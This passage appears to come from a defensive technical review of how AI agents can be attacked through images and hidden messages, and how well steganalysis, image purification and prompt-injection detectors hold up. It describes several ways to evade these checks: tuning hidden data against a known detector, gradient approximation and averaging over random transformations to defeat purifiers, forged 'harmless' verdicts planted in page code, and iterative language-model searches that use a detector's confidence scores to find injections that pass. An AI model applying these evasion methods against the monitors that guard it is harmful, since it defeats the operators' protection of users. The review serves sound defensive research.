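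A defender who knows the hiding method may need few examples to retrain a detector. *StegGNN* (2026), which introduces a hiding method, reports that the detector SRNet passed 95% accuracy against it after retraining on about 100 pairs of clean and stego images. The paper treats the need for these pairs as an obstacle for the detector because they are hard to collect in practice, but a defender who has the hiding program can generate them.

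### When the pictures or the hiding method change

Sun and colleagues next tested detectors on the image collection they had not trained on, while keeping the hiding method the same. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Hiding method | Training images | F1 on the same collection | F1 on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | Baluja (picture) | ALASKA II | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | HiNet (picture) | DIV2K | 1.00 | 0.24 |
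| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet (text) | DIV2K | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | FNNS (text) | ALASKA II | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS (text) | DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS (text) | ALASKA II | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On a balanced test set, an F1-score of 0.03 means that the detector found only about 1.5% to 3% of the stego images, depending on how many clean images it flagged, and classified the rest as clean.

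The first four rows are among the worst cases. Most of the neural detectors remained nearly perfect on two of the picture-hiding methods, PRIS and CRoSS, whichever collection the detectors had trained on. Some of the losses may also come from the hiding networks, which Sun and colleagues trained separately on each collection, because networks trained on different photographs may leave different traces.

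Changing the hiding method lowered scores even more. SiaStegNet scored 0.98 on HiDDeN after training on it, but 0.03 on CLPSTNet and 0.00 on the other three text methods. StegNet, trained on the picture-hiding method StegFormer, scored 0.98 on StegFormer but 0.01 on CRoSS. CRoSS changes a picture far more than any other method in the benchmark, and detectors trained on it find it almost every time. StegNet had evidently learned to detect StegFormer's particular traces rather than altered pictures in general.

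Some hiding methods leave similar traces, so a detector trained on one can work on others. XuNet, trained on CRoSS, scored 0.86 to 0.88 on three other picture-hiding methods. But detectors trained on hidden pictures rarely found hidden text, and vice versa, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.30.

Video detectors have the same problem. Some methods hide data in the way a video encoder divides each frame into blocks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *A H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Algorithm Based on CU Block Structure Gradients* that these methods largely evade existing detectors, which look for changes in other parts of the video code, such as the motion between frames.

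Hiding methods worked better on new pictures than detectors did. CLPSTNet still recovered 86% to 98% of its messages intact when it was trained on one collection and used on the other. With a new set of harmful instructions, the rate fell to 38%, although only about 12% of characters were wrong. A language model could probably still understand many of the messages with errors.

Most of these tests used one detector trained on one hiding method. An operator could run several detectors, and Sun and colleagues expect this to catch more hiding methods but not to solve the problem of unknown ones. It would also add false alarms. If 12 detectors each flagged 1% of clean pictures and made their mistakes independently, together they would flag about 11%.

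In *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed both the pictures and the hiding method between training and testing. They trained six standard detectors on photographs of faces, using their own hiding network, and tested them on general photographs with other picture-hiding methods. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One detector, SRNet, was right 50% to 56% of the time on most methods, but about 90% of the time on one called Weng.

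Their alternative tries to extract the hidden picture. They run a hiding network in reverse and train it to return a clean picture unchanged, but to return the hidden picture when given a stego image. If the output differs too much from the input, the program reports a hidden picture. During training, they also randomly weaken the traces of hiding so that the network learns to recognise both strong and faint ones.

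This method was 98% to 100% accurate on DIV2K, 81% to 91% on a second collection and 77% to 87% on a third. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off between clean and stego pictures after looking at results on DIV2K, so the other two collections better indicate how the method would perform on new pictures. It applies only to pictures hidden inside pictures, not to short text messages.

### Cover-source mismatch

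Cover-source mismatch is the difference between the clean images used to train a detector and those found where it is used. The "source" is everything that shapes an image before anyone hides data in it, including the camera, its settings, the editing software and the compression. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews more than 100 papers on the problem. One study it cites found that changing the camera raised a detector's error rate from 15% to the level of guessing.

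Changing a picture's source matters little to most image classifiers, but it alters the noise that steganalysis detectors use to find hidden messages. Mallet and colleagues explain that hiding a message often shifts a picture's statistics much less than changing its source does.

A simplified calculation shows how ordinary editing can have this effect. Suppose that neighbouring pixels contain independent random noise x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all with the same spread. A simple denoising program might average each value with the next:

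(x₁ + x₂) / 2 and (x₂ + x₃) / 2.

Both results contain half of x₂, so they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of +0.5. A simple sharpening program might exaggerate the difference between neighbours:

2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₃.

Now x₂ lowers the first result and raises the second, and the correlation is −0.4. Hiding random data moves either correlation towards zero. A detector trained only on denoised pictures would learn that a weak positive correlation suggests hidden data, so it might flag every sharpened picture.

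In this example the mismatch causes false alarms, but the low scores in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues mean that the detectors missed nearly all of the stego images. An operator therefore cannot assume that a detector's errors on unfamiliar pictures will be false alarms rather than missed stego images.

Researchers have known about the problem for almost 20 years. In 2010 the organisers of a public steganalysis contest, BOSS, added images from a different source to the test set, and every competitor did worse on them. Many studies still do not test for this problem. Shehu, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Image Steganalysis*, examined 26 studies and found that 11 used a single standard image collection. They chose the studies by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

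Attackers can also choose where their cover images come from. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* investigates hiding messages in AI-generated images, because detectors trained on photographs may perform poorly on them. Such images are common on the web, so an agent can't treat them all as suspicious.

### Matching the training pictures to the target

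One response is to train on as many sources as possible. The full ALASKA collection contains 80,000 images from 479 camera sensors, but variety alone has not been enough. Another response is to train several detectors, each on a different source, and use the one that best fits the image. This works only if one of those sources is close enough to the target.

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) describes TADA, a method that creates a training set to match the pictures under inspection. TADA needs a few hundred of these pictures but not labels showing which ones contain hidden data. It applies a small filter to the defender's own unprocessed photographs and compresses them with the same settings as the inspected pictures. It adjusts the filter until the noise residuals of the two sets have similar distributions and similar relationships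 between neighbouring pixels. A further constraint keeps the filtered photographs realistic. The defender then hides messages in copies of the resulting photographs and trains a detector on them.

To test this, Abecidan and colleagues used photographs by three Flickr users, each with a different camera. A detector trained on a user's own pictures misclassified only 1% to 3% of them. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose when each substitute replaced those pictures in training.

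| Training pictures | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compression settings, no other matching | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| A mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Best-fitting source for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The ranges for TADA cover three cases, in which all, half or none of the pictures it learned from contained hidden data. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on the Sony and Nikon pictures, but on the Canon pictures the detector was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

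The conditions favoured the defender. The hidden messages were long, and the defender knew the hiding method and the message length. All the pictures in each set came from one camera and had the same compression settings, and TADA had 500 of them to learn from. An agent on the web may see only one or two pictures from each source. Websites also commonly resize pictures, and Abecidan and colleagues say their simple filter cannot imitate resizing.

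TADA is better suited to an agent that reads many pictures from one supplier, such as scans from one office or product photographs from one studio. The operator would need to repeat the process whenever the supplier changed its equipment or software.

### Hiding tuned against a detector

The hiding methods discussed so far take no account of the detector, and even the benchmark by Sun and colleagues does not assume that the attacker knows which detector the defender uses. An attacker with a copy of a neural detector can use it to choose changes that lower the detector's score. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) describes earlier methods of this kind, which tailor content-adaptive hiding to a particular network. The recipient can still read the message, but its traces do not match the patterns that the detector has learned.

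The defender can respond by creating such images and retraining the detector on them, and the attacker can anticipate this and adjust the method again. According to the same paper, the defender does not know the exact settings of the hiding method, and the attacker does not know exactly which images the defender trained on. The paper therefore treats the contest as a game in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

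Game theory offers some guidance but no complete solution. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Omego, Rahman and Nebel, 2024) discusses earlier models in which the best detector adds up weighted evidence from each part of the picture. The best hiding strategy against this detector is much harder to work out. The models also depend on assumptions that don't hold for real pictures, such as that pixels vary independently of one another.

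Few researchers test their detectors against attacks tuned to evade them. Shehu and colleagues found such tests in only five of the 26 studies they reviewed, and some of those tests were weak. One changed the numbers inside the neural network instead of the image's pixels, but an attacker who only sends images cannot change those numbers. None of the 26 studies tested a standard multi-step pixel attack on the usual image collections with both main types of hiding, in pixel values and in JPEG data. A high score in this literature is therefore seldom evidence that a detector would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

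An attacker targeting an agent has less freedom than these methods assume, because the agent's extraction tool must still be able to read the message. But the attacker may be able to choose among many pictures and wordings of the instruction, and submit only a combination that the detector does not flag.

### A limit on every detector

Better training cannot remove every error, because clean and stego images can be so alike that no detector could reliably separate them. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured this similarity with relative entropy. If P(x) is the probability of image x among clean images and Q(x) its probability among stego images, then the relative entropy e, in bits, is

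e = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The sum covers all possible images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, in which case a detector can do no better than guess.

To see how small 0.1 bits is, suppose that the only available evidence is a property found in 50% of clean images and 68% of stego images. Then

e = 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.68) + 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.32) ≈ 0.1.

Let α be the detector's false alarm rate and β the share of stego images it misses. Cachin showed that every detector must satisfy

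α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ e.

If the detector never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the first term disappears. The rest becomes log₂(1/β) ≤ e, so

β ≥ 2^(−e).

At a relative entropy of e = 0.1 bits, a detector with no false alarms misses at least 93% of stego images. Under the full formula, a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of clean images can still catch no more than about 10% of stego images. Catching 98% with no false alarms would require a relative entropy of at least 5.6 bits.

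The bound applies to any detector, however much data or computing power it has. But nobody can calculate e for real photographs, because nobody knows their true distribution. Cachin warned that the value of such results depends on how well the model fits real data. For instance, in the model, a message encrypted to look like random bits is perfectly hidden if the clean messages are also random bits, but a prison guard would not let inmates exchange random bits.

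A defender who sees many images from the same sender has more evidence. If 100 independent images all contain hidden data and each contributes 0.1 bits of evidence, the total is 10 bits, and the lower limit on the miss rate falls from 93% to about 0.1%. This could help against someone who leaks data over weeks, but an attack on an agent may need only one image.

### The square root law

A picture with more pixels can hold more hidden data, but the amount an attacker can safely hide usually grows more slowly than the number of pixels. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, states the square root law, under which the amount that can be hidden securely is proportional to the square root of the space available.

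Ker's simplest version treats each of n pixels as an independent random bit that is 1 with a fixed probability. A message that uses m of the pixels slightly changes how often 1 occurs, so the expected number of 1s moves by an amount proportional to m. The number also varies by chance between clean pictures, by an amount proportional to √n. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on

m / √n.

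If the ratio m/√n keeps growing as pictures get larger, some detector can become as accurate as the defender likes. If it shrinks towards zero, every detector eventually becomes unreliable. To keep the risk of detection constant, m can grow only in proportion to √n.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 bits is the most an attacker can hide in a 512 by 512 picture at an acceptable risk:

| Picture size | Pixels | Safe message | Bits per pixel |
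|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 1,000 bits | 0.0038 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 bits | 0.0019 |
| 2048 × 2048 | 4,194,304 | 4,000 bits | 0.00095 |

Under the square root law, quadrupling the number of pixels in an image only doubles the size of the message that can be hidden safely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested this on digital images with three hiding methods and four steganalysis methods, and the results closely matched the law.

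The law helps defenders against attackers who want to move large amounts of data, but it helps less against prompt injection, because an instruction does not have to grow with the picture. An attacker who hides the same 500 characters in a picture with four times as many pixels halves the ratio m / √n, which makes the message harder to detect. The law describes how the number of bits that can be hidden safely changes with picture size, but not what that number is for any particular picture.

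The square root law assumes that hiding a message changes the statistics of the picture, so *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) goes too far in describing it as valid for any hiding method. Someone who knew the exact distribution of clean pictures could in theory match it perfectly, and the length of the safe message would then grow in proportion to the number of pixels. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that nobody is likely to know this distribution for real photographs. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also cites models with proportional growth, and attributes the disagreement to different views of what counts as a realistic hiding method.

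In *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), the safe message length for content-adaptive methods scales with the square root of the number of pixels multiplied by the logarithm of that number. Going from 1024 by 1024 to 2048 by 2048 pixels then increases the safe length by a factor of 2.2, instead of the 2 given by the square root alone. According to the study, the law also needs adjusting for how much texture a picture contains.

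### False alarms when hidden messages are rare

Even a detector that stays accurate on new images raises too many false alarms if stego images are rare. Suppose only ten of the million images in the earlier example were stego images. A detector that catches 98% of stego images and flags 2% of clean ones would raise about 20,000 false alarms and correctly flag about ten images. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged images would reduce the false alarms to about 400 if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors trained on similar photographs are likely to make many of the same errors on images from an unfamiliar source.

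For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about ten clean pictures in a million, a false alarm rate of 0.001%. Published tests are usually too small to establish such a low rate. Sun and colleagues set aside about 1,440 of their ALASKA II photographs for testing. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms in a million pictures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.001%, an operator would need to test about 300,000 clean pictures without a false alarm, all from the same sources as the pictures the agent opens.

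## Can altering an image destroy what is hidden in it?

An agent's software can alter every image before anything else opens it, instead of deciding which images are hostile. It can re-save the image with stronger compression, shrink and enlarge it, add noise, have a generative model redraw it, or replace it with a written transcript. Altering every image avoids the false alarms that make steganalysis hard to use on the open web, but harmless images lose detail too.

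Whether altering an image destroys hidden content depends on how much that content relies on exact pixel values. A message in the least significant bits relies on them completely, and an adversarial perturbation relies on them partly. An instruction written in the image hardly relies on them at all, so it usually survives any alteration that leaves the image readable.

### Why hidden bits are easy to destroy

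The example below halves two rows of pixels by averaging neighbours, then enlarges them again by repeating each value:

```
Hidden bits    100 102 105 103            last bits 0 0 1 1
  halved       101     104
  enlarged     101 101 104 104            last bits 1 1 0 0

Dark stroke    200 200  40  40 200 200
  halved       200      40      200
  enlarged     200 200  40  40 200 200
```

All four hidden bits come out wrong here. Across a whole picture, about half the bits would be wrong, which is no better than guessing. The dark stroke, which is part of a letter, is unchanged. A thinner stroke might turn grey but would often stay legible.

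JPEG compression has a similar effect. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Changing one pixel value by 1 shifts the strength of any pattern by at most 0.25. If the step is 10, rounding removes at least 97% of these shifts.

Adding noise can alter an image even less. Software can replace the last bit of each colour value with a random one, which erases any message hidden in those bits and changes no value by more than one. Erasing a message spread over larger changes takes stronger noise.

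Sun and colleagues lightly processed images that had text hidden in them by five different methods. They tried shrinking the images to 75% and enlarging them again, JPEG compression, and storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. After each of these, no messages were recovered intact with any of the five methods, including three that had recovered most messages intact from untouched images. The colour test used JPEG's highest quality setting, so very little visible damage was enough to stop messages being recovered intact. Sharpening did less harm, and its effect varied between methods.

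Re-saving every image is therefore an easy way to protect an agent that has an extraction tool from fragile payloads. The software has to re-save the image before the tool or a code runner can open it, and has to keep the original where neither can access it. Re-saving also invalidates a digital signature on the file, so an agent that forwards a signed image should send the original.

### Hiding methods that survive processing

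Web platforms already process many uploads, which destroys some payloads before an agent sees them. Sun and colleagues tested this with DeepMIH, which hides one picture inside another. They uploaded ten stego images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then tried to extract the hidden pictures from the downloaded copies. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, which did not compress these uploads further, but were lost on Facebook, which did.

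Ten images per platform is a small test. If a quarter of payloads survived on Facebook, ten losses in a row would happen about one time in 18. The test also covered only one hiding method, and a platform can change its processing at any time.

An attacker can learn how a platform processes images by comparing uploaded images with the downloaded copies. Sun and colleagues estimated Facebook's processing this way and retrained DeepMIH with a simulation of it between the hiding and extraction stages. Before retraining, colour values in the extracted picture were wrong by an average of 73 on a scale of 0 to 255. Retraining reduced this error to 16, still well above the error of less than 1 for images that no platform had processed. These figures do not show whether writing in the hidden picture would be legible.

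Sun and colleagues propose that platforms randomly vary their compression to make it harder to simulate, but they did not test this. An attacker could train on a range of compression settings instead of one, though the message would probably have to be shorter or the changes to the picture larger.

An agent's operator has two advantages over a platform here. The attacker can download the platform's processed copy but normally cannot see the copy that the agent's software makes. The operator can also compress images more heavily, because the agent's copy only has to be good enough for the task.

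### Perturbations and attackers who plan for the alteration

Adversarial perturbations survive ordinary image processing better than hidden bits do, but it still disrupts many of them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CrossMPI, an attack that alters only the image. They computed perturbations on one small open model and tested them on that model and four others. On a set of everyday photographs, the attack succeeded in 90–100% of cases without a defence. JPEG compression cut this to 6–13%, random resizing and padding to 5–25%, and small random rotations to 10–23%.

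They also tested SmoothVLM, which runs the model on several copies of an image with random parts masked and combines the answers. At most 10% of attacks still worked on any of the three image sets, but the model has to run several times for each image.

Very light processing does much less. *FAIRP* (2026) studied images planted in a collection that a model searches for answers. It took the images from 100 successful attacks and applied mild JPEG compression, a slight blur, a 3% crop, or shrinking to 90% and enlarging again. Most of the attacks still worked after each treatment, though resizing did the most damage.

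The perturbations in both studies were designed without accounting for the processing, and an attacker who does account for it may defeat the defence. In 2018 Guo and colleagues proposed input transformations, including JPEG compression, to protect image classifiers from adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues broke such defences the same year.

An attacker normally computes a perturbation by following the gradient, which measures how the model's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. JPEG compression rounds values, so a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the result the same. The gradient is then zero, and the search cannot proceed. Athalye and colleagues' attack applies the real transformation when calculating the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

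If the defender alters images at random, the attacker can average over many random alterations. With T as a random alteration, x as the image, δ as the perturbation and L as a score for how close the model's output is to the attacker's goal, the attacker looks for a small δ that maximises

average over T of L(T(x + δ)).

Such a perturbation works for many possible alterations, so the attacker does not have to predict which one the defender will use.

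Attackers who plan for the alteration do not always succeed. *Control Your View* (2026) attacked neural networks that compress images, trying to make them reconstruct a different picture. Applying light JPEG compression first stopped the attack completely. When the attacker included an approximation of JPEG in the search for an attack image, the attack worked on one of four networks with some loss of quality, worked marginally on another, and still failed on the other two.

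### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

After simple transformations failed, researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. A purifier adds noise to the incoming image to drown out any perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise and fill in plausible detail. The noisy image is

√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. DiffPure, the standard method, uses a fixed amount that corresponds to an α of about 0.94. On the scale of 0 to 255, this is like adding noise with a typical size of 33 steps. Perturbations in tests are often limited to 4 or 8 steps.

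The same noise also obscures small lettering, which the diffusion model may then redraw as letter-like shapes that spell something else. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this loss in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise gradually and compares the vectors that a vision encoder produces for successive versions of the image. When two successive vectors are nearly the same, DiffCAP stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the image.

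They measured how many questions about images LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered correctly. The questions came from TextVQA, which covers writing in photographs, and VQAv2, which covers their contents more generally. The attack changed each colour value by up to 4 steps to cause wrong answers, and it was not designed to get past the defence.

| Treatment | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
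|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained JPEG compression | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

Both purifiers removed nearly all of the attack's effect. On clean images, however, the model lost 44% of its correct answers about writing with DiffPure and 24% with DiffCAP, compared with 10% and 6% on general questions. JPEG compression preserved writing better but stopped less of the attack. This is a poor trade-off for an agent that works from screenshots, where most of the useful information is small text. Purification also took about 2.3 seconds per image with DiffPure and 1.1 with DiffCAP, and a browsing agent may take a new screenshot at every step.

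Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against two attacks designed with the defence in mind, which could change each value by up to 8 steps. One calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the purifier, and the other also averaged over random alterations. Under the more effective attack in each case, LLaVA's accuracy with DiffCAP fell from 25.1% to 21.7% on TextVQA and from 69.9% to 65.4% on VQAv2. The largest relative drop was for OpenFlamingo, another open model, whose captions for one set of photographs fell in quality score from 62.7 to 50.6.

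These results are encouraging, but stronger attacks may be possible. Averaging over random alterations should strengthen an attack on a defence that adds random noise, yet it weakened the attack in four of the eight combinations of model and test set. Both models also date from 2023. On the other hand, the attacker only had to spoil an answer, which is easier than making an agent issue a particular tool call.

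Purifiers for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against better attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) outperformed earlier adaptive attacks on diffusion purification by a large margin. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) explain in *TARO* that researchers had substantially overstated the robustness of some purifiers because they tested them with attacks that did not compute gradients through the whole purification process or did not account for its randomness. They also cite DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, broad changes to the image and can cause standard diffusion purification to fail. Removing such changes takes more noise, which destroys more of the picture. Fu and colleagues did not include DiffBreak in their tests on vision-language models, so DiffCAP's resistance to it is unknown.

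### How readable text fares

Chen and colleagues refined images to make commercial models issue an attacker's tool call, then tested several defences on those images. The table gives the share of 100 cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
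| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Transcript with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Altering the image helped in every case, but only GPT-5.5 became hard to attack, and only after shrinking and enlarging the image. Gemini was the least affected, which fits its ability to follow very small and faint text. Legibility does not explain why shrinking and enlarging protected GPT-5.5 far better than Claude, since GPT-5.5 followed lettering 12 pixels high in 34% of cases and Claude in only 12%.

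These figures come from a test that favoured the defences, because Chen and colleagues refined the images only against undefended models. Their search needs only the model's responses, so an attacker could run it with the alteration in place and might find that larger lettering or different wording works.

Some of the drop may not come from the defences. The search stopped at the first image that worked, and a model's responses can vary between runs, so a few of the unaltered images might also have failed if the researchers had sent them again. The table does not include that comparison.

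Altering an image can help an attacker. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, shrinking the image made instructions hidden in foliage and cloth readable. Five generic alterations gave little protection against those instructions.

### Replacing the image with a transcript

The most drastic alteration is to discard the image and give the agent only a description or an OCR transcript. Bit-level payloads and perturbations then never reach the agent's model. An instruction written in the image still reaches it, but as text that the software can filter or mark as untrusted.

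Chen and colleagues did not test this. In their transcript defences, the model still received the image, along with a transcript by GPT-5-mini. Removing injections from the transcript helped little by itself because the model could still read them in the image. Marking the full transcript as untrusted worked better, perhaps because the label drew attention to the hostile sentence and warned against obeying it. Part of the benefit comes from the warning rather than the transcript, since an instruction to treat text in images as data cut the rate to 11% on Claude and 14% on Gemini with no transcript.

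Replacing the image entirely with a transcript would prevent the agent's model from reading the original, but the model that writes the transcript still has to read it. If that is a vision-language model, an attacker can use a perturbation or a written instruction to try to control what it writes. That model should therefore have no tools and no access to private data. A conventional OCR program does not follow instructions, but it misses some of the text that a vision-language model can read.

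Replacing an image with a transcript also loses more detail than any other method here. A transcript may be enough for a scanned letter, but it leaves out the shape of a graph and the appearance of a hotel room. An agent that clicks on points in a screenshot also needs to know where each button is, which a plain transcript does not include.

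## Do prompt-injection detectors withstand attackers who know them?

Most published detectors do not withstand an attacker who can try an injection, see whether the detector flags it, and revise it. In October 2025 researchers reported an automated search that beat three of four text classifiers in 90% to 94% of cases on one model. A year later, detectors that inspect screenshots did little better against pop-ups written to look harmless. A defence from June 2026 kept attack success rates below 10%, but it retrains the agent's model instead of filtering what the model reads, and its developers tested it with weaker attacks.

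### Classifiers that read text

The simplest detector is a small language model that labels text as hostile or harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector all work this way. Their developers took a version of BERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, and trained it further on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial service with the same purpose, but its design is not public. The agent's software sends each tool result to the classifier and withholds any that scores above a threshold.

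These classifiers take little compute because they are small: one version of Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, while the models that run agents have billions. But a classifier learns only from the attacks in its training data, and it classifies text without the user's request, even though whether a sentence is an attack often depends on that request.

### Checks with a secret task

Two other detectors test what the content does to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls them secret-knowledge defences because they rely on a test the attacker is not supposed to know about.

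DataSentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret code word and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted content. If the model repeats the code word, DataSentinel accepts the content. If the model instead follows an instruction in the content and omits the code word, DataSentinel raises an alarm. Its developers trained the model against a simulated attacker to make it more sensitive to injections.

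MELON runs the agent once normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results from the first run. Suppose the guesthouse page contains an instruction to email a stranger. The normal run may send one email to the user's friend and one to the stranger. The second run no longer includes the request to email the friend, but the agent may still email the stranger. When the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the tool results. The extra run adds computation to every task.

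Both methods assume that an injection affects the model in the test the same way it does in the real task. An attacker can therefore look for injections that affect the model only in the real task.

### Detectors for screenshots

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents that work from screenshots. It looks for unusually plain pictures and for wording that prompts the reader to act. It runs without a graphics processor and takes 1.8 seconds per screenshot, nearly all of it for OCR.

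The first check rests on an observation that attack screenshots have less varied detail than ordinary web pages. At each pixel, SnapGuard measures how sharply the brightness changes, here called g. It then calculates the variance of g over the whole picture:

variance = average of g² − (average of g)².

SnapGuard flags screenshots whose pixel values have a variance below 4,450. Du and colleagues chose this threshold so that at most 5% of harmless pictures would fall below it. The variance is the average of the squared values minus the square of their average. For four pixels with values of 0, 0, 0 and 200, it is 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500. If the last value is only 100, the variance falls to 1,875, which is below the threshold.

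For the second check, SnapGuard runs OCR on the original picture and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can make pale text easier to read. It searches the extracted text for prompts to click, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and commands that override the agent's task.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language model trained to detect prompt injections. The model receives the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot, and returns a verdict, its reasoning, the location of the injection and the attacker's likely goal. It runs alongside the agent and finishes sooner, so the agent does not have to wait.

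WARD's training had three stages. The first used 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless. The second added attacks on the detector itself, such as text telling it to ignore suspicious content. In one test, where injections were hidden in a page's code together with a forged verdict of "harmless", the smaller version of WARD caught 35% of the attacks without the second stage and all of them with it. In the third stage, a language model rewrote injections until they got past WARD, a second model discarded those that no longer made sense as attacks, and WARD trained on the rest.

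### Results on fixed attacks

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. Its dataset has 991 hostile and 2,707 harmless text samples, and 2,022 hostile and 948 harmless images. Some detectors caught attacks that used explicit instructions or visible changes to an image with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely missed attacks that gave no explicit instruction or changed an image imperceptibly.

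The second of these gaps is large, since 390 of the 991 hostile texts contain no explicit instruction. Some are part of a form that prompts the agent to enter the user's personal details, and others are captions that a captioning model wrote for a perturbed product picture. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but raised slightly more false alarms, and some attacks still evaded both text and image detectors.

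Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with other detectors on closely matching data. The table shows how often each detector flagged harmless screenshots and four kinds of attack. The text detectors worked on text that an OCR model had extracted.

| Detector | Harmless screenshots | Pop-ups | Planted posts | Pixel changes across a page | Perturbed product picture on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
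| GPT-4o, asked to look for attacks | 0% | 84% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier on image features | 30% | 47% | 44% | 71% | 28% |
| SnapGuard | 14% | 70% | 71% | 53% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 2% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-4o detected readable attacks well and never flagged a harmless screenshot, but it missed every perturbation in the last two columns. The image classifier and SnapGuard caught many of the pages with altered pixels, but they flagged the perturbed product pictures about as often as harmless screenshots, so those flags did not help identify attacks. Across the study's eight attacks, SnapGuard had a detection rate of 66% and an F1-score of 0.75.

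WARD did far better. Both versions caught every attack in four benchmarks they were not trained on, and raised false alarms on only about 0.25% of 7,605 steps by an agent doing harmless tasks. The attacks in those benchmarks are delivered as text or page elements, so the perfect scores do not cover pixel perturbations.

### How a search uses the detector's answers

The study in *The Attacker Moves Second* came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. Against the four classifiers and MELON, they used a search that works in rounds:

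1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a selection of earlier injections with their results, and writes eight new ones.
2. The software places each injection in a tool result and runs the protected agent.
3. It records what the agent did, whether the detector raised an alarm and how confident the detector was. Another model turns this record into a score from 1 to 10.
4. The software stores the best injections, keeping a varied set, and the next round begins.

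Attackers who can see a detector's confidence score can use it to refine injections that are still being rejected. A falling score shows that the latest attempt came closer to passing than the one before, whereas a yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance while every attempt fails. Attackers with a copy of a steganalysis detector use its score in the same way.

A detector can do well on a fixed test and still offer little protection against repeated attempts. Suppose that it catches 95% of the wordings that would work on the agent, and that the attacker tries k of them at random. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

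1 − 0.95^k.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once reaches 92% after 50 attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. The search could make up to 800 attempts per case and used the results to guide later ones.

The table gives results on AgentDojo. The attack success rates come from 80 of its cases, and the share of user tasks completed comes from the full benchmark. The agents in the first three columns ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

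| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
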